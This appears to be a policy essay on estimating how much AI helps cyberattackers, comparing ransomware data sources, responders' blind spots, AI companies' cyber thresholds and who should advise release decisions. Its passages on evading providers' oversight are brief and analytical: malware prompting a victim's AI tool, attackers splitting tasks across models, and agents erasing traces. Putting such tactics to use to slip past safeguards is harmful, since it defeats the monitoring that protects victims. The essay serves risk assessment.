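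Coveware and Chainalysis nearly agree on the share of victims who paid in 2025, which Veeam reports as one in four, but they disagree about 2024. Chainalysis's rate for that year was 63.8 percent, while Coveware's quarterly rates ran from 25 to 36 percent. Victims' behaviour therefore changed dramatically within a year by Chainalysis's figures, but slowly by Coveware's.

The way victims are counted could explain some of the fall in the payment rate. Chainalysis can trace payments but not refusals, so it needs a count of victims from elsewhere. If it uses the attacks that gangs claim on their websites, the rate would come out too high, because Mandiant warns that these sites mostly name victims who refused to pay, and many payers would be missing. The rate would also fall if gangs claimed more attacks while the number of payments stayed the same. A 50 percent rise in claims would bring it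 from 63.8 percent down to about 43, more than half of the fall to 28.

It isn't even certain whether total ransomware payments rose or fell in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) follows Chainalysis in comparing $820 million for 2025 with $892 million for 2024, but analysts had had an extra year to find payments for 2024. The first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, slightly less than the first estimate for 2025, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million. Someone asking whether AI had increased gangs' income could therefore get either answer from Chainalysis's data, depending on which estimates they compared.

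Sources also differ on how gangs get in. Half of the victims in the Sophos survey blamed phishing or another malicious email, and 18 percent blamed a software flaw. In Mandiant's ransomware cases, email was too rare to be listed as a cause. Sophos asked managers for their opinion, while Mandiant examined the evidence, but the two may also be describing different stages of an attack. If an access seller broke in with a phishing email and then sold the access to a gang, the manager may blame the email, while Mandiant records a prior compromise.

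Such choices directly affect estimates of uplift. Murray and colleagues built their no-AI baseline from threat intelligence and past cases. They estimated about ten gangs for ransomware against small firms, partly by assuming that 29 percent got in through a software flaw. Using Mandiant's 27 percent would give about nine gangs, while Sophos' 18 percent would give about six and cut the baseline harm by more than a third. Using Sophos' average recovery cost could raise the baseline harm, because it is more than twice the $0.8 million per successful attack that Murray and colleagues used, though Sophos' victims are probably larger.

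### What responders miss about criminals

The claim that responders know criminals best holds for only some terms in the harm formula. Responders and negotiators have good evidence on how successful attacks proceed and what they cost. They have very little on how many attackers there are and how often they try, because nobody has a reason to hire an investigator when a gang fails to get in.

Because of that gap, responders cannot tell whether AI has made an attacker's attempts more likely to succeed. Suppose a gang succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts one year, and in 100 of 500 the next because AI has made it better at breaking in. Its success rate has doubled, but responders see 100 cases in both years. LockBit's seized records, which listed affiliates who never earned anything, are better evidence of failure than any responder's files.

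*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* (2026), an essay on threat intelligence, cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15 percent of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. Some victims who don't go to the police hire a private company instead, so responders see cases that the police don't. But hiring specialists costs money, and firms with ten employees or fewer made up only 5 percent of Coveware's cases, though most businesses are that small. Responders may therefore be among the last to notice if AI lets gangs extort small businesses, such as bakeries and dental practices, that weren't worth the effort before.

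Victims who hire incident responders usually want confidentiality, so responders publish only totals and a few anonymous cases. Response companies can't compare their client lists, and outsiders can't tell whether two companies' figures include the same victim.

Responders also choose what to publish, and most of them sell something. Sophos makes firewalls, and its survey found that attackers encrypted data in 50 percent of attacks that a firewall had detected early and in 71 percent of those that it missed. Sophos takes this as evidence that firewalls play a key role. It may be right, but firms with a well-run firewall probably also have better backups, passwords and staff, which could explain some of the difference. Veeam's paper sensibly advises against relying on a ransom payment, but that advice also helps Veeam sell its backups.

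Observers disagree about which ransomware gang is the largest. Mandiant found that the Qilin ransomware service named the most victims on its website in 2025, but Akira was the most common ransomware in Mandiant's own investigations. A gang whose victims usually pay will name fewer of them, so it may look smaller in public counts than it is.

Negotiators' mistakes about criminals have cost their clients money. When police seized LockBit's servers, they found that the gang had kept stolen files that victims had paid it to delete. Many advisers had recommended paying because they thought future victims would refuse to pay a gang that broke its promises. The files seldom appeared in public after a payment, which seemed to confirm this. The negotiators had years of experience of how LockBit treated victims, but they couldn't see what it did with the data.

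In another case, from January 2020, Coveware was negotiating with what seemed to be a Chinese gang when the criminals stopped answering. Coveware told its client that the gang would probably never return. The gang came back weeks later and said a virus had sickened the whole team. Coveware took this for an excuse until the pandemic spread, and now thinks it was quite likely true. Knowing how a gang usually behaves is a poor guide when conditions change, as they do when a powerful new AI model appears.

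Experience also helps least with the newest criminals. An established gang has a record of prices, threats and kept or broken promises, but a lone attacker may have none. Attacks by individuals and very small groups rose from 13 to 17 percent of Coveware's cases between the first and second quarters of 2026. AI might explain the rise, since it can do the work of staff these attackers lack, but so might the break-up of larger gangs. Coveware doesn't attribute the rise to either.

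Responders therefore have the best current and broad picture of how criminals attack and what the attacks cost.

### Why AI use is hard to see

A model can write the same script a person would. An investigator who finds the script on a victim's server can test what it does, but usually can't tell whether the gang spent ten minutes or two days on it, and so can't measure the uplift, which is the time AI saved.

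Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. This is good evidence about how attackers got in, but weaker evidence about how much AI helped them. If a gang used AI to scan a thousand servers and broke into one that nobody had updated, the missing update would be the cause of the breach, but AI may still have saved the gang a week. Mandiant also reports that attackers used AI to be more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development.

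AI leaves traces when it runs on the victim's computer. QUIETVAULT, a program that steals passwords and access keys, checks whether the infected computer has an AI tool installed. If so, it has the tool search for useful files using a prewritten prompt, which investigators can find.

Attacks can get faster without AI, so speed can't replace direct evidence that attackers use it. The median time between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of the findings by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), attributes the drop to better cooperation between criminals. Access sellers increasingly install the buyer's preferred malware during the first infection, so the buyer can start at once.

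Another measure of speed, the time before a ransomware intrusion is discovered, moved the opposite way. Victims discovered 56.5 percent of intrusions within a week in 2024, so the median was a week or less, compared with nine days in 2025. If AI made gangs faster, it didn't shorten their time in the network. They may have used the extra time to look for backups, which Mandiant says they now attack systematically, or victims may have been slower to notice. Time in the network is therefore a poor measure of how much AI helps attackers, though it gives defenders a useful baseline.

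AI developers, by contrast, can read exactly what an attacker asked their models for, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts it banned, so they have the best direct evidence that attackers use AI. But they can't see what the attacker would have done without it. A request for a password-stealing script may look the same whether the attacker can't get one elsewhere or already has three and wants a tidier version. Google combines its records of Gemini use with evidence from real incidents, so for some attacks it can see both how the attacker used Gemini and what happened in the incident, but even that doesn't show what the attacker would have done without AI.

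Investigators occasionally get into the attacker's own systems. Gambit recovered the Mexican operator's materials, and the security company Check Point watched a server on which someone was developing malware called VoidLink. Check Point used internal documents and code on the server to reconstruct how the developer had used AI and how long the work took. An experienced programmer could estimate how long the same work would take without AI, and comparing the two times is the closest thing to a measurement of uplift in a real case. Such evidence depends on attackers protecting their own computers badly, which leading state services are less likely to do.

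### What responders know about state hackers

Incident responders deal with spies as well as criminals. Of the attacker groups Mandiant investigated in 2025, 41 percent wanted money and 16 percent were spies, up from 8 percent a year earlier. Mandiant could not tell what another 37 percent wanted. FireEye, which owned Mandiant at the time, discovered the SolarWinds operation that intelligence agencies had missed.

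Their evidence on spies is poorer, though. In espionage cases the median time to discovery was 122 days, and North Koreans in false IT jobs also lasted 122 days. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program that maintains their access, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so an investigator who arrives there on day 400 has no record of the first 310 days, including how the intruders got in.

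State groups also work on systems that leave investigators little evidence. A suspected Chinese group put the BRICKSTORM malware on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. The group then copied virtual machines and took passwords from the copies without switching them on, so the security programs inside never raised an alarm. Investigators who uncover such a case learn a lot about top-tier technique, but not how many people the intrusion took or how many similar ones remain undiscovered.

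A change in the mix of cases can also look like an improvement in attackers. Across all of Mandiant's investigations, the median time to discovery rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. Kutscher's summary says this probably reflects growing sophistication. The full report cites the number of cases involving spies and North Korean workers, who try to stay hidden. A larger share of those cases would raise the median even if no group had become better at hiding.

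### Which evidence may fade

The essay on threat intelligence compares six sources of evidence about AI in cyberattacks and asks how long each will remain useful.

| Source | What it reveals | Why it may fade | Who has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of models | What a model can do in a controlled setting | Models solve new tests too quickly | Governments, AI companies, testing organisations |
| Defenders' use of AI on real systems | Whether models find real flaws | Probably lasts, but companies publish selectively | Security and AI companies |
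| Free AI attack-testing tools | The least that attackers can do | Makers may sell or withhold them | Anyone |
| Criminal forums and markets | What ordinary criminals want and buy | Criminals may move to private channels | Researchers and security companies |
| Investigations of attacks | How attackers used AI in a real case | Attackers and AI may hide their traces better | Victims and responders |
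| AI companies' usage records | What attackers asked a model to do | Attackers may run models themselves | AI companies |

The essay describes better prospects for the first three, which are evidence about AI, than for the last three, which are evidence about attackers. Researchers can build harder tests, for instance by setting AI attackers against AI defenders, but they can't make criminals talk in public or make them use a model that keeps records.

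AI companies' usage records are the most detailed source and perhaps the easiest to lose. Attackers will probably leave commercial models if open ones become about as cost-effective, if safeguards block too much of their work, or if most attacks don't need the best model. Stricter safeguards make a model less useful to criminals, but the company can't record what criminals do after they leave. An attacker can also divide the work among several companies' models, so that each company sees only a part that looks harmless.

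AI may reduce what investigators learn about spies more than what they learn about ransomware gangs. An AI agent that deletes its traces could keep a spy hidden for longer, but a ransomware gang has to contact its victim to get paid. In 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases in 2025, the victim first learned of the attack from the attacker. Responders will probably still know how often their clients face extortion and what it costs, even if they know less about how the gangs carry out the attacks.

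The no-AI baseline is getting harder to measure for a different reason. If nearly all attackers now use some AI, investigators can no longer see what they would do without it, and older investigations go out of date. Beacon, part of a commercial security-testing kit that criminals often misuse, turned up in 28 percent of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and in 2 percent in 2025. A baseline from 2021 would describe criminals who used different tools and faced different defences.

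A company deciding whether to release a new model needs to know what attackers can already do with the AI on sale. Responders' recent investigations include the effects of that AI, so their findings can inform the decision even when nobody can tell which parts of an attack the AI helped with.

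## Whose knowledge should decide an uplift judgement

The view that responders' knowledge may settle how dangerous a model is combines a claim about attackers with a claim about experts. In full, the argument is:

1. A new AI model is dangerous to the extent that it adds to the harm attackers do.
2. Nobody can estimate the harm it adds through a tier of attackers without knowing what that tier already does.
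3. Organised criminals and mid-level state groups gain most from AI, and the leading state services gain least.
4. The people who know the tier that gains most should therefore decide how dangerous the model is.
5. Incident responders know organised criminals and mid-level groups best.
6. So responders' knowledge is decisive.

Some of these claims are doubtful. The middle tier gains most only on some measures, and responders know ransomware gangs much better than they know North Korea's hackers. But even if those claims were true, nothing before line 4 would justify its step from "this tier gains most" to "those who know this tier should decide".

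The most useful knowledge is whatever could change the decision. A household's largest expense may be its rent, but it already knows that figure. Whether it can afford a holiday may depend on a smaller car repair bill that hasn't arrived yet, so the mechanic can tell it something more useful than the landlord can. Similarly, people may already know well enough how much the middle tier of attackers gains from AI, while the top tier's smaller gain is still uncertain.

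The argument for setting aside knowledge of what leading state services can do also relies on that knowledge, because no one can establish that those services gain least from AI without it. The people who have it usually work for rival intelligence agencies.

### The price at which the ranking flips

In the invented example that compared the tiers, AI added $500 million of yearly harm through the middle tier and $200 million through the top tier. The top tier's $200 million came from eight extra successful operations a year (88 instead of 80) at $25 million each. If *D* is the damage per success, the top tier adds more harm than the middle tier when:

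> 8 × *D* > $500 million, so *D* > $62.5 million

The ranking therefore reverses if a top-tier operation does two and a half times as much damage as the example assumed, even if AI still makes the top tier only a tenth more successful. Nobody has a good estimate of the damage done by stolen weapon designs, so an error that large is easy to make.

Rare disasters could also reverse the ranking. Suppose one top-tier success in a thousand causes $40 billion of damage, perhaps by disabling a power grid. That would raise the average damage per success by $40 million, to about $65 million. At 80 successes a year, such a disaster would happen about once every twelve years, so a decade of past cases could easily include none.

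The number of extra operations matters as much as their price. If the model allowed 20 more successes instead of eight, the top tier would match the middle tier at the original $25 million.

A company deciding whether to release the model should care more about the total harm the model adds than about the ranking of tiers. Suppose the company would withhold any model that added more than $900 million of harm a year. This one adds about $705 million, including the low tier's $4.5 million. If responders are confident that AI multiplies middle-tier harm by between 1.4 and 1.6, the total is between about $605 million and $805 million, and the company would release the model either way. But if top-tier damage per success could be anywhere from $10 million to $100 million, the total ranges from about $585 million to $1.3 billion. An expert on the top tier who knew whether that damage was above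 or below $49 million would settle the decision, even though that tier gains little from AI.

With other ranges, responders' knowledge would settle the decision. For example, if nobody knew whether AI multiplied middle-tier harm by 1.2 or by 2.5, the total could be $405 million or $1.7 billion. The argument therefore holds only if the harm AI adds through the middle tier is the uncertainty most likely to change the decision, and if responders can reduce that uncertainty. This may often be true, but someone has to show it for each model and each decision.

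### Five questions and who can answer them

Splitting an uplift judgement into five questions makes it easier to share among experts. The table lists who is best placed to answer each one.

| Question | Top tier | Middle tier | Low tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do? | AI testers, with advice from state hackers | AI testers | AI testers |
| What does the tier do now? | Rival intelligence agencies | Responders and police for gangs, agencies for state groups | Forum researchers, police |
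| Which step holds it back? | Rival intelligence agencies | Police with seized records, ransom negotiators | Researchers who run trials with novices |
| Would it adopt the tool? | Rival intelligence agencies | AI companies, responders, researchers who read gangs' chats | AI companies, forum researchers |
| What harm follows? | Agencies and the owners of what was stolen | Insurers, responders, payment analysts | Insurers, researchers who survey victims |

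AI testers can find out what a model does, but they need help choosing what to test. Rodriguez and colleagues found that tests of AI hacking concentrated on finding and exploiting software flaws, and often neglected hiding from security software and keeping access to a network. A spy service needs the neglected skills to stay in a ministry's network for years. Testers who took advice only from ransomware experts could therefore miss much of what a model offers the top tier of attackers.

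Rodriguez and colleagues look for the step that holds attackers back by finding stages of an attack that take a lot of resources and that AI could make much less demanding. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, a stage counts as a bottleneck if it takes at least a tenth of the attack's resources. That rule is easy to apply, but it could miss some bottlenecks. Ransom negotiations might take only 5 percent of a gang's working hours and still limit its income if only two of its members can conduct them. A victim's negotiator who has waited days for the gang's replies might notice this shortage.

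AI companies have the most direct evidence on adoption. Google's threat intelligence group recorded more than 12,000 attempts from over 20 countries to use AI in cyberattacks, which Rodriguez and colleagues used as their starting point. Records like these can't show who considered using AI and decided against it, or who runs a model privately. Leaked chats reveal some of this about gangs, but the only source on a state service may be an agency with access to that service's staff or computers.

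Even agencies find it hard to estimate the harm done by top-tier attackers. An agency may know which files a rival stole without knowing how much harm the theft will do. If the files were missile designs, the armed forces that use the missile would have to judge how much easier it had become to defeat.

Answering one question can make others unnecessary. If AI already on sale can do everything the model does, equally well and as cheaply, the model adds almost no harm and the company doesn't need experts on attackers. If the model can do something new but a tier of attackers wouldn't use it, nobody needs to know what that tier could already do.

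### What AI companies' thresholds cover

Most leading AI companies have published safety frameworks with thresholds, which are levels of ability or harm at which they promise more testing or stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, compares its six member companies' thresholds for cyberattacks in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026).

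The forum found that the thresholds centre on two dangers. One is a model that significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other is a model that carries out whole attacks without human help. The frameworks generally set no threshold for what highly skilled, well-resourced groups could do with a model. This table summarises the thresholds as of January 2026:

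| Company | What crosses the threshold | Attacker specified |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their use | Moderately skilled |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm | None |
| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected company network, automated use of critical zero-days, or widespread damage from scams | None |
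| Microsoft, "High" | Meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Low to medium skill |
| Microsoft, "Critical" | Help in exploiting major flaws, or in new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Low skill for the flaws, expert and well resourced for the new attacks |
| OpenAI, "High" | Removing what stops attackers from operating on a larger scale | None |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Zero-days for many hardened systems, or whole new attacks, without human help | None |

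The exact wording only partly supports the forum's summary. Four of the six companies specify no attacker. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", and a gain by a leading state service could meet that test as easily as a gain by novices. Microsoft's highest level explicitly covers a model that helps "a well-resourced and expert actor" devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

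No company has a threshold specifically for organised crime, the group that supposedly gains most from AI. Amazon's "moderately skilled" attacker has an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, which is closer to the low tier than to an experienced ransomware gang. A threshold for autonomous attacks would cover a model that ran a gang's attacks for it, but might not cover one that made the gang's own hackers twice as productive.

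The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that OpenAI's High threshold requires automation, although AI might massively help human hackers before it automates their work. The wording leaves some room for such a case. The threshold covers a model that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and automation appears after the word "including", which suggests there could be other ways to remove them. But OpenAI gives no example of another way, so a tester would have to decide how much help to skilled people counts.

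The forum suggests two reasons for the lack of attention to highly skilled groups: they may get less immediate value from AI tools, and they may pay more attention to international norms. The first is the familiar argument that the top tier has little left to gain. The second is weak, since Russian intelligence hid malware in SolarWinds' updates and a Chinese group spent years inside American infrastructure. The forum also warns that these groups could do great harm. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had already used advanced AI agents throughout their operations.

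The forum also leaves open how to compare a little help for many novices with a lot of help for one attacker planning a huge operation. The novices matter more if we count the people helped, but the single attacker could matter more if we count the harm. Murray and colleagues criticise capability thresholds more generally because they measure what a model can do instead of the harm it causes. They prefer limits like those in aviation, where American rules require failures that would bring down an aircraft to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Without a limit on harm, the calculation about the $900 million model would lack its $900 million figure, and nobody could tell whose knowledge would change the decision.

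### What the companies have changed since

The April revision of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds a lower set of warning levels, but only for biological and similar weapons and for risks from AI research and misaligned AI, not for cyberattacks. When a model reaches a threshold for misuse, Google also considers what other publicly available models can do, so its baseline is the AI that attackers can already get. If those models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google considers the added risk of releasing its own model probably low.

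Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, sets thresholds for two kinds of chemical and biological weapons work, for misaligned AI and for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. An AI company can write a policy about the top tier of users, as this one does in other fields. The threshold for new biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team with millions of dollars, and the recommendations for automated research cover users whom leading states support. The weapons threshold compares the team with one that has only a fixed baseline of AI, for example the best available in 2023. Over several years, many small improvements could cross a threshold measured from 2023, even if each new model added little to the one before it.

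OpenAI's thresholds mattered most in 2026, because one of its models reached the highest level. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in its coming model Astra. Eleven days later, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company was rewriting the framework. The Critical definition seems to have survived at least until November, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* explains the model's Critical rating in nearly the same terms as the January definition.

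The companies say little about whom they consult. The Frontier Model Forum based its report on discussions among experts at its member companies. Some of these experts may know criminals well, since Google owns Mandiant, whose yearly report the forum recommends as a source on how attackers behave. Under its framework, Google brings in outside experts "as needed" and outside bodies, including governments, "where appropriate". Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its risk reports. OpenAI based its August conclusion about Astra on its own tests and on "expert assessments", without identifying the experts. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it intended to involve external organisations as its approach developed.

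Rodriguez and colleagues are more specific about their sources. They chose typical attacks using data from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, a CSIS list of major incidents, reports by security companies, and the views of experts in industry and universities. These sources represent responders' knowledge well but include no intelligence agency. The study therefore had more evidence about spies that companies had caught than about those that only a rival intelligence service knew of.

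### Three decisions that need different experts

To decide whether to release a model, a company has to compare the good it would do with the harm it would add across all tiers of attackers. The company needs testers first, to show whether the model offers attackers anything new. If it does, the company needs someone who can answer the open questions that could change its decision. That may be a ransom negotiator if the model writes better extortion messages, or an intelligence agency that knows whether a hostile state is short of zero-days if the model finds them in equipment used by power companies.

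Limiting access involves deciding whom to trust. GPT-6 Cyber went first to selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for authorised security work. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI said the model had helped find 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser and develop working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. Refusing honest defenders such a model could slow their work, but loose checks could admit an attacker who has a convincing company website.

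The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can fake their credentials and that trusted organisations can employ untrustworthy people. Novices would probably fail a careful check, but North Korea's IT workers have passed many job interviews, and Chinese intelligence has built credible consulting firms. An agency that knows about such front companies could be more useful for checking applicants than a responder. Responders know better which defenders need the model, and the forum notes that strict checks could shut out small organisations. But many companies that investigate intrusions also sell security testing, so they would benefit from getting access.

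A company that limits access also has to prevent theft. Even if the top tier of attackers would gain little from using the model, its hackers are the most capable of stealing it, and the company can't vet who uses a stolen copy. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that Google raised its security standard for misuse risks to guard against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside governments. Guarding against leading state services would require a much higher standard.

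Defence spending depends on how much harm a measure prevents, and uplift is only part of that. In the invented example, AI brings middle-tier harm to $1.5 billion a year and top-tier harm to $2.2 billion. Suppose $50 million spent on backups and updates would cut middle-tier harm by 10 percent, or $150 million. Spending the same amount on searching government networks for hidden spies would cut top-tier harm by 5 percent, or $110 million. Backups and updates are the better purchase, although the top tier does more harm. If the search cut top-tier harm by 7 percent, it would save $154 million and be slightly better.

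Responders and insurers can say which measures stop criminals, and agencies can say what would uncover spies. People who run small hospitals and water companies know which measures their staff could maintain. Meserole expects AI to affect such organisations especially strongly, since automation makes it worthwhile to attack places that skilled attackers used to ignore. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy proposal from October 2026, lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among security problems that have lasted for decades. Spending on maintenance and recovery would help against all three tiers, so it may be a good choice even when nobody can say which tier gains most.

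### Whether agencies or responders should lead

The best argument for relying on agencies is that they can combine more evidence. An intelligence agency has intercepts that responders can't see, as well as what responders publish and what victims and companies tell it privately. The NCSC already combines such sources, and it can work with government testers like AISI, so one government could in principle cover all five questions. Agencies also don't have the commercial interests of companies that sell firewalls or negotiate ransoms.

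But more evidence doesn't ensure a better judgement, as the NCSC's mistaken 2024 forecast about training data showed. Outsiders can't check secret evidence, and agencies that hack have reasons to hold some of it back. AI companies might also hesitate to give a government so much control over which models they sell.

A break-even figure could make secrecy less of a problem. A company could ask an agency whether the average damage from a rival intelligence service's operations is above or below $49 million, instead of asking for everything the agency knows about that service. The agency could answer without revealing a source or a method. The company still couldn't check the answer, but it would know exactly how much its decision depended on it.

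Incident responders have a good claim to lead the judgement because their knowledge is current and outsiders can partly check it. Mandiant, Coveware and Sophos publish figures on the same crimes, and when they disagree, outsiders can investigate why. Responders can also discuss a gang with an AI company without a security clearance. If the middle tier of attackers adds the most harm and its gain from AI is the least certain, the people who investigate its attacks every week should have the most influence.

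However, responders don't see failed attacks, and their experience comes from earlier models, while a release decision concerns a model that no criminal has used. They may also lack independence. If Google relied on Mandiant, which it owns, to judge a Google model, the company would be assessing its own product, so it would also need outside responders.

How soon a mistaken judgement is discovered may matter more than who knows most. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that misuse is less dangerous when a company runs the model itself, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse first and the company can then withdraw the model. That is plausible for ransomware, which victims typically discover within days, but much less so for spies, who can stay hidden for more than a year. A company that underestimates criminals' uplift may find out from incident responders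 within months, while a mistake about a leading state intelligence service could go unnoticed for years.

If the company can withdraw a model, agencies' advice on the top tier is therefore most valuable before release, and responders' evidence on criminals can correct the judgement afterwards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so the company needs both before releasing one.
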